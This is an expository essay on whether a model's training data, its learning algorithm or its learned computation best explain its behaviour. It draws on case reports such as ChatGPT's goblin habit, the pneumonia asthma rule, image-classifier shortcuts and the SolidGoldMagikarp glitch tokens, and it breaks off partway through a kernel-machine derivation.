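# Training Data and the Interpretation of Machine Learning Models

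## The question, and what counts as data and as algorithm

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Such models filter spam, rank social media posts, estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and write text. They also do things that their developers did not intend. Someone trying to find out why can look at the training data (the examples the developers fitted the model to), the learning algorithm (the procedure that did the fitting), or the learned computation (the steps that the finished model carries out). People who build and study models disagree about how much the training data explain, compared with the other two.

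The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton's essay on what people mean when they call a model interpretable, gives a simple example. Suppose the only orange things in a collection of labelled photographs are basketballs. An image classifier fitted to that collection might learn to label anything orange a basketball, and it would still score well on new photographs from the same source. Someone who looked through the photographs might well guess this, but nobody could find it out by reading the code, which contains no reference to colours or sports.

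### How a model comes about

A developer starts with an architecture, which fixes the kind and order of the calculations that turn an input into an output but leaves open a large set of numbers, the weights. These start out random. The developer also chooses an objective, which is a formula for how wrong an output is, and an optimiser, which is a rule for changing the weights so as to make the outputs less wrong. Training then repeats one step many times over: run an example through the architecture with the present weights, measure the error, work out for each weight whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce that error, and move every weight a little in the helpful direction. In its simplest form the step is

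$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w L(w, x)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the training example, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Data and learning algorithm both enter at every step, which is why it takes some care to separate their contributions afterwards. When training ends the weights stay fixed, and architecture and weights together turn each new input into an output. What a user types into a chatbot is an input in this sense. It becomes training data only if the developer later fits weights to it.

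The procedure takes very little code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a single file of 200 lines that trains a small language model and generates text from it. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy writes. Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026), a write-up of the script, reports that training takes about a minute on a laptop. It also lists what a full-size model adds: trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, hundreds of billions of weights, months on clusters of graphics processors, and two further kinds of training after the first. Karpathy's remark holds for the core procedure, but much of the difference between this small model and a commercial chatbot is not in the code.

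Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and the optimiser corrects the weights as it goes. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering a question. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen by the developer, such as questions paired with good answers, and teaches the model a style of responding and a range of tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs rather than copying supplied answers, a reward signal scores each one, and the optimiser changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score may come from a person, a program that checks whether some code runs, or a second model trained on people's comparisons between pairs of answers.

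The reward signal is hard to classify as either data or algorithm. It is not training data in the narrow sense, since nobody collected the scored outputs beforehand, and reading all of the pretraining text would reveal nothing about it. It is not architecture either, because the same network can learn under many different rewards. It serves as an objective, but its content often comes from human judgements, and the comparisons that record those judgements do count as training data. This matters in practice because a reward signal led one language model to habitually mention goblins.

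The order of the examples is similarly hard to classify as data or algorithm. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for studying how training unfolds, point out that data seen late in training influence a model more than data seen early. Two runs on the same examples in a different order may therefore produce different models. Order probably belongs with the settings of the learning algorithm, but saying that two such runs used "the same data" is already a slight simplification.

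### Three things called "the algorithm"

People who ask to see "the algorithm" may mean the training code, the architecture or the learned computation. The feed of the social network X, formerly Twitter, makes a convenient example because the company has published parts of its code, first in March 2023 and again in January 2026. In its documentation, X (2026) describes a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen actions, from liking the post to reporting it. A weighted sum turns these into a score:

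$$\text{score} = \sum_i c_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

The multipliers $c_i$ are positive for actions such as reposting and negative for blocking, muting and reporting.

Twitter's 2023 release included code for training its ranking models. *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (2023), a review by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines what the release revealed. The training code shows that the models output a probability for each kind of engagement, but it doesn't show why a particular tweet did or did not reach a particular user. The ranking rules are in the models, which Twitter had fitted to records of past behaviour, and it could release neither the models nor the records without violating users' privacy.

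Architecture alone supports a few firm predictions about a model's outputs, with no need for data. In X's current design, the network can relate a candidate post to the user's history but not to other candidate posts, so its predictions for a post are always the same whatever else is in the batch. The architecture does not determine whether the predicted probability of a like is 0.9 or 0.001.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and get the exact output for any input. In May 2026 X added a miniature pretrained ranking model, with two layers, to its release, so outsiders can now do this for the miniature. But they can get an output without understanding it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) borrow three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, what steps and representations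 it uses, and how a physical device carries out those steps. For a neural network, researchers know the physical level essentially completely, down to each multiplication, but they mostly lack the other two. Someone who knew the steps and representations could predict outputs for inputs nobody had tried and say which change to an input would alter the result.

Even when a model's whole computation is visible, it may not be clear why the model learned that computation. *Explainability*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook, describes a scorecard for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Researchers derived it from data, and it is short enough to work by hand. A 26-year-old with three earlier arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, gets one point, which is below the threshold, so the card predicts no new arrest. The card shows every step of this calculation, but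 not why the age limits fall at 24 and 40. The chapter notes that explaining those limits might require understanding the learning algorithm and the data.

### Two kinds of "why"

"Why did the model do that?" can be a question about what in the model's history made it behave that way, or about what happens inside it when it does. The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, draws a related distinction between triggering causes and structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes because they give moving the mouse that effect. With a language model, the user's prompt is the triggering cause, and training is the structuring cause because it made this prompt lead to that output. The learned computation is the process that turns the prompt into the output.

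Biologists have long kept such questions apart. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposes studying machines somewhat as ethologists study animals. It adopts the scheme of Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked separately about a behaviour's mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. Training data bear on development, and inspecting the network bears on mechanism.

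"The basketball classifier responds to orange" is an answer about mechanism, and "every orange object in the photographs was a basketball" is an answer about history. The historical answer does not settle the mechanism, because the same photographs would also suit a classifier that used the ball's shape or the pattern of lines on it. Which of these rules a network learns also depends on the learning algorithm, and somebody has to test the network or look inside it to find out.

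Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, has generally described which mechanisms networks learn and leaves plenty of room for work on how and why they form, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Biderman and colleagues say more bluntly that most of this work neglects the "ultimate cause" of what it finds. One of their examples is neurons that respond to a single class of image, which once seemed a promising way to interpret a network. Later experiments showed that these neurons harmed performance, and researchers then found that they were left over from an early phase of training. Without this history, researchers could easily misjudge the neurons' importance. A newer approach, developmental interpretability, studies the training process itself, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes.

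### The claim in a weak and a strong form

The weak form of the claim about training data is that the code alone explains little of what a model does. Rahwan and colleagues hold this view, writing that source code may give "insufficient predictive power" over a system's output even when outsiders can get it. Several researchers who examined X's January 2026 release for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) agree. John Thickstun of Cornell objected that such releases suggest outsiders could use them to audit the feed, which Thickstun considers impossible.

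The weak claim also has more general support, which does not depend on any company's secrecy. In the original version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. A person may be able to step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, each part of the model may have an intuitive meaning, or people may understand the learning algorithm, which Lipton calls algorithmic transparency. Linear models, which multiply each input by a number and add up the results, have algorithmic transparency because one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Deep learning lacks it because nobody can guarantee in advance that its optimisation methods will work on a new problem.

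But the guarantee, where it exists, means only that there is one solution; it doesn't identify that solution. Lipton mentions a linear model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Someone could understand the learning algorithm perfectly and still not know the sign of that weight.

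The weak claim covers only learned behaviour. Code is enough to explain whatever programmers wrote by hand. For example, Narayanan found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, and Engadget reports that the 2026 code filters out posts more than a day old. The weak claim also does not favour data over the trained model. Of the researchers who spoke to Engadget, Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted to see the training data, while Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz complained that the trained model was missing.

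The strong form of the claim is that the data explain more about a model's behavior than anything else does. Narayanan states a version of this in a closing note, writing that, in general, two models with the same data and different algorithms will behave much more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data. Narayanan offers no measurements, but reasons that the patterns a recommendation model exploits are patterns in the data.

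James Betker (2023) goes further in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*. Betker, then at OpenAI, had trained many generative models and noticed that, given the same dataset, enough weights and enough training time, nearly every model converged to the same point. Large image generators with quite different architectures produced the same images, as did two different methods of generating them. Betker concludes that architecture, settings and choice of optimiser do not determine how a model behaves: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." On this view, a name like ChatGPT or Claude refers to a dataset, not a set of weights.

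This is testimony from someone well placed to notice, but the post contains no figures, and its concrete examples are all image generators. It compares only large models that have trained for long enough, which excludes the cases where architecture would make the most difference. Betker also does not say whether a reward signal counts as data or as algorithm, although ChatGPT had gone through reinforcement learning.

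Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, had already accepted much of Betker's premise but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They agree that most of the information in a working model comes from the world, through the data, and they think this is why people cannot grasp it. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact set for Go, and networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, are hard to compress below about 100,000 numbers. Someone who heard the contents and label of every image read aloud would still not understand the whole. But the code that defines such a network runs to fewer than 100 lines. They conclude that, for now, people best understand networks through their objectives, learning rules and architectures. By "understand" they mostly mean being able to build and alter such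 systems, and their argument gives little help to someone asking about one output.

Others hold that explanation has to come from the learned computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms as necessary for understanding its behaviour, and they ask that an explanation match the model's intermediate steps, layer by layer, as well as its outputs. An account based on training data alone could not meet that standard, however well it predicted the model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not deny that the structure inside a model comes from regularities in its data. They acknowledge that their programme depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn, which Lillicrap and Kording doubt.

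Biderman and colleagues treat data as one influence among several, alongside objectives, architectures and optimisation dynamics, and they give an example that challenges the strong claim. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to depict women in a given profession at the rate found in US labour statistics. Matching the share of women in the training images to that rate is not enough, and no known training method gives the desired result. The data affect the output rate, but the developer cannot infer that rate from them.

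The strong claim therefore needs two separate tests. The first is whether changing the data alters a model's behaviour more than changing the learning algorithm does. The second, which is much harder, is whether a person who examines the data can predict what the model will do. Betker could be right about the first while Lillicrap and Kording are right about the second.

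## Case reports: odd behaviours traced to their source

A case report starts with something odd that a model did and works back to a cause. It records what the investigators had to find out to explain the behaviour, but it cannot show how much training data explain in general. Of the four here, only the goblin case is recent; OpenAI published its explanation in April 2026. The other three concern models that were much smaller or that developers have long since replaced.

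### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff then checked ChatGPT for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and staff did not look further until GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and mentioned such creatures much more often. By then some users were seeing goblins mentioned in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

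The first real clue came from sorting the answers by personality setting. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which began the conversation with a standing instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that in the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction to be playful explains some of this, but the parts that OpenAI quotes do not mention creatures.

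Staff then looked at the reinforcement learning stage, using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, where nobody had selected Nerdy. OpenAI had applied the reward only to outputs produced under the Nerdy instruction, but the same weights produce the answers under every setting. During training, mentions without the instruction rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some of the model's own outputs, including ones that mention goblins, become fine-tuning examples and strengthen the habit. A search of the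 fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

Explaining the habit in GPT-5.4 mainly required knowledge of the rewards, because the scores favoured creatures. For GPT-5.5, someone who read the fine-tuning data could have noticed the goblins and predicted the habit, but would have needed the reward signal to know why the goblins were there.

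Neither explains why a model first started calling things goblins. Reinforcement learning can only reward words that a model already produces, so some model must have been doing this before the reward made the habit common. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo reports that users had noticed it for at least a year. OpenAI also does not explain why a reward for nerdiness should have favoured mentions of creatures.

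OpenAI writes only that "the evidence suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training. It does not report the direct test, which would be to train the same model again without that reward and count the mentions of goblins. Its fixes are not a substitute for that test. Mentions fell after it retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but removing the instruction would have had that effect whatever had happened in training. It then removed the reward signal and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later model without goblins would not show which of the two steps had worked. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it.

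### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in the United States that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the project also tried a method that learns readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

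The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death was wrong, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it matched the records. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

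The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, although they could not look inside the networks to check. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma patients. They worried more that a network might contain similar patterns that nobody had thought of, for example about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

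Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 facts about each. Such a model has the form

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant that sets the baseline risk, each $f_j$ is a curve for one fact, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of facts that matter in combination. A person can plot every curve and read off how much it adds to a patient's risk. The asthma term came out negative again, and a doctor could delete it or redraw it.

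Three quite different learning methods had now found the same pattern, which suggests that it came from the records rather than from any one algorithm. Anyone who had compared death rates with and without asthma could have predicted the rule, but that comparison would not have explained it. The 46 facts cover medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but none of them records whether a patient went to intensive care, so the dataset alone could not have provided the explanation. It came from people who knew how hospitals treated asthma. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML*, the slides for a talk, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

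Nobody seems to have tested how much each of these reasons contributes. A test would need to compare asthma patients who received intensive care with similar patients who did not, and Caruana and colleagues report no such comparison. They point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care to collect better data. The explanation is very plausible, but it rests on medical knowledge rather than an experiment.

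The newer model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but said this needed further investigation. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, explains that the 1990s team missed the chest pain pattern because their rule learner produced no rule about it. So the choice of algorithm still affected which patterns people could see in the records.

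In one model, the curve for heart rate was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Its developers checked the data and found no patients in that range, apparently because whoever compiled the records had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

### A photographer's tag and a hospital's scanners

Image classifiers provide the standard examples of shortcuts, where a model gets the right answer by relying on something irrelevant that happens to appear with it. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its master's reactions.

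Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers that did about equally well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the small patches of a picture. The other was a deep neural network. They used a method known as layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a model's output and gives every pixel a share $R_p$ of the responsibility, so that the shares add up to the output:

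$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

For horse pictures, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a small tag giving the picture's source.

The researchers went back to the photographs only at this point. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and the tags were distinctive of horses. No one had noticed, since people rarely look through a dataset of this size in full. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the makers of the collection had gathered it automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark.

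Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the explanation by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse", and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". These results are good evidence that the classifier relied on the tag. They do not show what it would have learned from a collection without tags, although that is fairly easy to guess in this case.

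The neural network had trained on the same tagged photographs, but removing the tag hardly changed its answers. The algorithm alone may not explain this difference between the two classifiers, because the network had also been pretrained on other data. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes another neural network trained on the collection, in which the tag counted heavily towards the answer "horse". Someone who knew about the tags could have warned that a classifier might use them without being able to predict which classifiers would.

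The network in the 2019 study also had a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers padded the edges of each photograph before training. The padding around aeroplanes continued the sky and was mostly plain blue, and the network came to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. The researchers missed this when they checked heatmaps by hand and found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups. The training code added the padding, so a person browsing the original photographs would never have seen it.

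The same problem was tested better in medicine. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it; guessing gives 0.5. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from both sources combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.815 on Indiana images.

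The combined score was high because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a model could do well just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it classified 99.95% of the NIH images correctly. Its heatmaps often highlighted a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the token. Nearly three quarters of the regions in an average NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% confidence, so cropping out the token would probably not have removed the shortcut.

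The decisive experiment used counterfactual retraining, which means training again with some of the data removed or changed. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals but kept the overall rate at 5%, and they used the same architecture and training procedure throughout.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH in the training set | AUC on new images from these two hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
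|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals. The more unequal the rates, the better it scored on the training hospitals' images, but its Indiana scores were lower with every unequal training set than with the equal one. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the experiment changed one property of the data and the network's behaviour changed with it. The experiment does not identify the features that the pneumonia network used.

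The same problem arose within a single hospital. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error on the test images, and the two had different rates of pneumonia. The researchers learned only after looking at the images by hand that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored one set of images with inverted colours.

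### The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described strings of text that OpenAI's models could not repeat. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182". A version of GPT-3 responded to other strings with evasions, insults or remarks such as "You are a banana."

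A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed list. A separate program, the tokeniser, builds this list before training by repeatedly merging pieces of text that often occur side by side. GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared a list of 50,257 tokens. For each token the model holds an embedding, a row of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. Rumbelow and Watkins were sorting these embeddings into clusters to see whether tokens with related meanings lay together. When they looked up the token nearest the middle of each cluster, the same few odd strings unexpectedly kept appearing. The embeddings of these strings were among the closest to the average of all the embeddings.

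The researchers then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token on the list and gave the failures to ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. Most were harmless fragments, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty", but about 133 were "truly weird". In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they tested three models that anyone could download. One was GPT-J, which was made outside OpenAI but used the same token list. After being shown three examples of the task, it repeated 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, compared with all 100 ordinary words and all 100 nonsense strings.

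*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* offers a "possible, partial explanation" for the anomalous tokens: the tokeniser's list may have come from a rougher scrape of the web than the text used to train the models. A string common in the scrape but missing from the training text would have its own token, but the model would have had almost no training on it. Readers who commented on the paper found that several of the strings were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members take turns counting upwards. Comments that contain only a number are an obvious thing to filter out of training text. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, notes that another anomalous token probably refers to a member with 163,477 posts on the forum.

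Later work tested this account more widely. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents a way to find poorly trained tokens in many language models. It found few in GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser and weights came from the same data, and more in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reused a tokeniser made from other data. The models also differ in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. *Glitch token catalog*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts how often each GPT-2 token occurs in a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. The rarest tokens overlapped heavily with the known anomalous ones, and most of the rare tokens that its author tried did misbehave, so in this case the data could be used to predict the odd behaviour.

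Some details of the usual account are unsettled. OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 does not mention a separate dataset for the tokeniser, and *Fishing for Magikarp* did not confirm " SolidGoldMagikarp" itself as a poorly trained token in GPT-2. One commenter also suggested that ChatGPT treated some of the usernames as numbers because they had appeared among numbers in its training text, which would mean they were not entirely missing from it.

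Some tokens may be rare for reasons unrelated to filtering. *A new class of glitch tokens*, another LessWrong post, discusses " practition". The tokeniser created this fragment early on and later created separate tokens for " practitioner" and " practitioners". The longer tokens then covered nearly every occurrence, and the post reports only 13 cases of the fragment alone in the recreated training text. Here the merging procedure is enough to produce the mismatch, even if the tokeniser and model use the same text.

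Either way, an investigator could not have found these tokens from the training text alone, because they are missing from it, and would also have needed the token list to know what to look for. Investigators can use the weights to decide where to look, as Rumbelow and Watkins did, and people now use them to work out what a company's data lacked. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis of a model whose weights OpenAI published, identifies about 936 tokens with unusually small embeddings and concludes that they probably never occurred in training.

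### Which cases get written up

People usually publish an investigation when it has produced an answer, and nobody counts the ones that failed. We therefore can't tell much from four successes about how often knowing the data, or anything else, is enough to explain an odd behaviour. Even the successful investigations left some behaviour unexplained. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of their many thousands of GPT-3 outputs contained the fragment " newcom", and they didn't find out why.

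These cases were also unusually easy to investigate. A program can count the word "goblin", asthma is a single yes-or-no entry in a patient's record, and a tag sits in one corner of a picture. Someone trying to explain why a model flatters its users, or reasons badly about a certain kind of problem, has no such distinct feature to search for.

A plausible explanation based on training data can still be wrong. After OpenAI published its account of the goblins, a commenter on an online forum suggested that the habit came from an influential blog post that had called GPT-5 a "research goblin". The guess was plausible because language models do learn phrases from the web, but the commenter soon withdrew it after learning that users had noticed goblins months before the post appeared. Most explanations are harder to check, and only Zech and colleagues retrained their models on altered data to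 see whether the behaviour changed. Researchers can measure how reliable such investigations are by planting a behaviour with a known cause in a model and asking teams who don't know the cause to find it.

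## Theory: how data and algorithm combine to produce a prediction

A case report can show what investigators needed to know to explain one behaviour. Whether data or algorithm matters more in general has no single answer. The question is partly one of arithmetic, and two training examples are enough to show why the answer varies.

In dataset A, the input 0 has the label 0 and the input 10 has the label 10. Dataset B has the same inputs with the labels swapped. One learning algorithm copies the label of the nearest training example, and the other draws a straight line through the two points.

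| Input | Method | Output from A | Output from B | Effect of swapping the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Copy the nearest | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Straight line | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4.9 | Copy the nearest | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4.9 | Straight line | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

At input 2, the data matter more than the method, since swapping the data changes the output by 10 or 6 and switching the method changes it by only 2. At input 4.9, which matters more depends on the starting point. If one starts with a straight line fitted to dataset A, swapping the data changes the output by 0.2, while switching to the copying method changes it by 4.9. If one starts with the copying method, swapping the data changes the output by 10 and switching the method changes it by 4.9.

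The effects of changing the data and changing the method also don't simply add together. The copying method gives 0 at input 4.9 on dataset A. Swapping the data adds 10 and switching the method adds 4.9, but doing both gives 5.1, not 14.9. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. We can therefore say whether the data or the algorithm matters more only after specifying the datasets, algorithms, inputs and starting point. Narayanan's claim that models with the same data behave more alike than models with the same algorithm leaves most of these unspecified.

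### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

Biologists have had a similar argument about genes and environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thinks it is even more absurd to divide a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

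Scientists often respond by asking about differences within a population instead. The usual method, analysis of variance, splits each individual's deviation from the average into parts:

$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + GE + e$$

Here $Y$ is the individual's measurement, $\mu$ the average of the whole population, $G$ the average for everyone with the same genes, $E$ the average for everyone in the same environment, $GE$ the interaction, and $e$ the remainder. Lewontin objects that the result holds only locally, because it depends on which genes and environments are common.

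In the two-dataset example, the method takes the place of genes and the dataset takes the place of environment. If all four combinations are equally common, the dataset accounts for 52% of the variance at input 4.9 and the interaction for 48%. The method accounts for none, because both methods average exactly 5 over the two datasets. If nine in ten models are instead trained on dataset A, the method's share rises to 46% and the dataset's falls to 28%, although both methods work exactly as before.

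Lewontin also warns that removing one source of variation can increase the total. In the example with equal frequencies, making everyone use the copying method would double the variance, from 12.5 to 25.

Lewontin allows one exception, which is when switching the method changes the output by the same amount whatever the dataset. The analysis then describes how the causes work and not just how common they are. But a small interaction in one range of conditions is poor evidence that the effects are additive elsewhere. The interaction is only 6% at input 2, for example, but 48% at input 4.9.

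Lewontin instead wants the "norm of reaction", a record of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. Such records are rare. Lewontin reproduces one that plots the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, with a line for each genetic type, and many of the lines cross. Nobody can collect such records for complex human traits, because the same genotype cannot grow up in many environments. Machine learning researchers are better placed, since they can train one algorithm on many datasets and many algorithms on one dataset.

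Some later writers accept much of this criticism but still think causes can be compared. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) agrees that it makes no sense to divide the credit in a single case, but thinks that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Northcott argues that analysis of variance measures this badly and proposes a different measure of causal strength. In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, Taylor (2006) criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the distinction between effects and measurable factors. The same confusion can arise with models, because learning that a change of dataset changes the output does not identify the property of the data responsible. Zech and colleagues came closer to identifying it in their X-ray study because they varied one property, the division of pneumonia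 cases between hospitals.

Many investigations do not need to divide credit between the data and the algorithm. Lewontin distinguishes dividing credit between interacting causes from deciding which of two alternative causes was at work. Whether ChatGPT's goblins came from a reward signal or a blog post is a question of the second kind, and it can have a clear answer.

### Predictions as sums over training examples

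Both methods in the example can be written in one form, which shows where data and algorithm enter:

$$f(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)\, y_i$$

The prediction for input $x$ is the sum of the training labels $y_i$, each multiplied by $s_i(x)$. At input 4.9, the copying method gives the nearer example a multiplier of 1 and the other 0, while the straight line gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Because the line's multipliers are nearly equal, swapping the labels hardly changes its output there.

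The labels come from the data, and the multipliers depend on both where the training inputs lie and how the algorithm measures similarity between inputs. The choice of similarity measure can change the output a great deal. Suppose an algorithm makes similarity fall off with distance along a bell curve, whose width is a setting of the algorithm, and scales the multipliers to add up to 1. At input 4.9 on dataset A, a width of 0.3 gives an output of almost exactly 0, a width of 1 gives 2.7 and a width of 10 gives 5.0.

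Kernel machines generalise this idea. They compare a new input with each training input using a similarity function, the kernel $K$, and add up the results, weighted by fitted coefficients. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) argues that a neural network is approximately a kernel machine too, even though it keeps no copies of its training examples.

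The argument begins with one training step. When the optimiser corrects the network's weights $w$ on a training example $x_i$, the output for another input $x$ changes too, to the extent that the same weights affect both. The dot product of the two gradients measures this overlap. If the steps are infinitely small, the output $y(x)$ changes during training at the rate

$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i L'_i \; \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i)$$

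where $L'_i$ is how fast the error on example $i$ rises with the output for that example. With the usual squared error it is simply the current output minus the label. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

$$y(x) = b(x) + \sum_i a_i(x)\, K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i)\, dt$$

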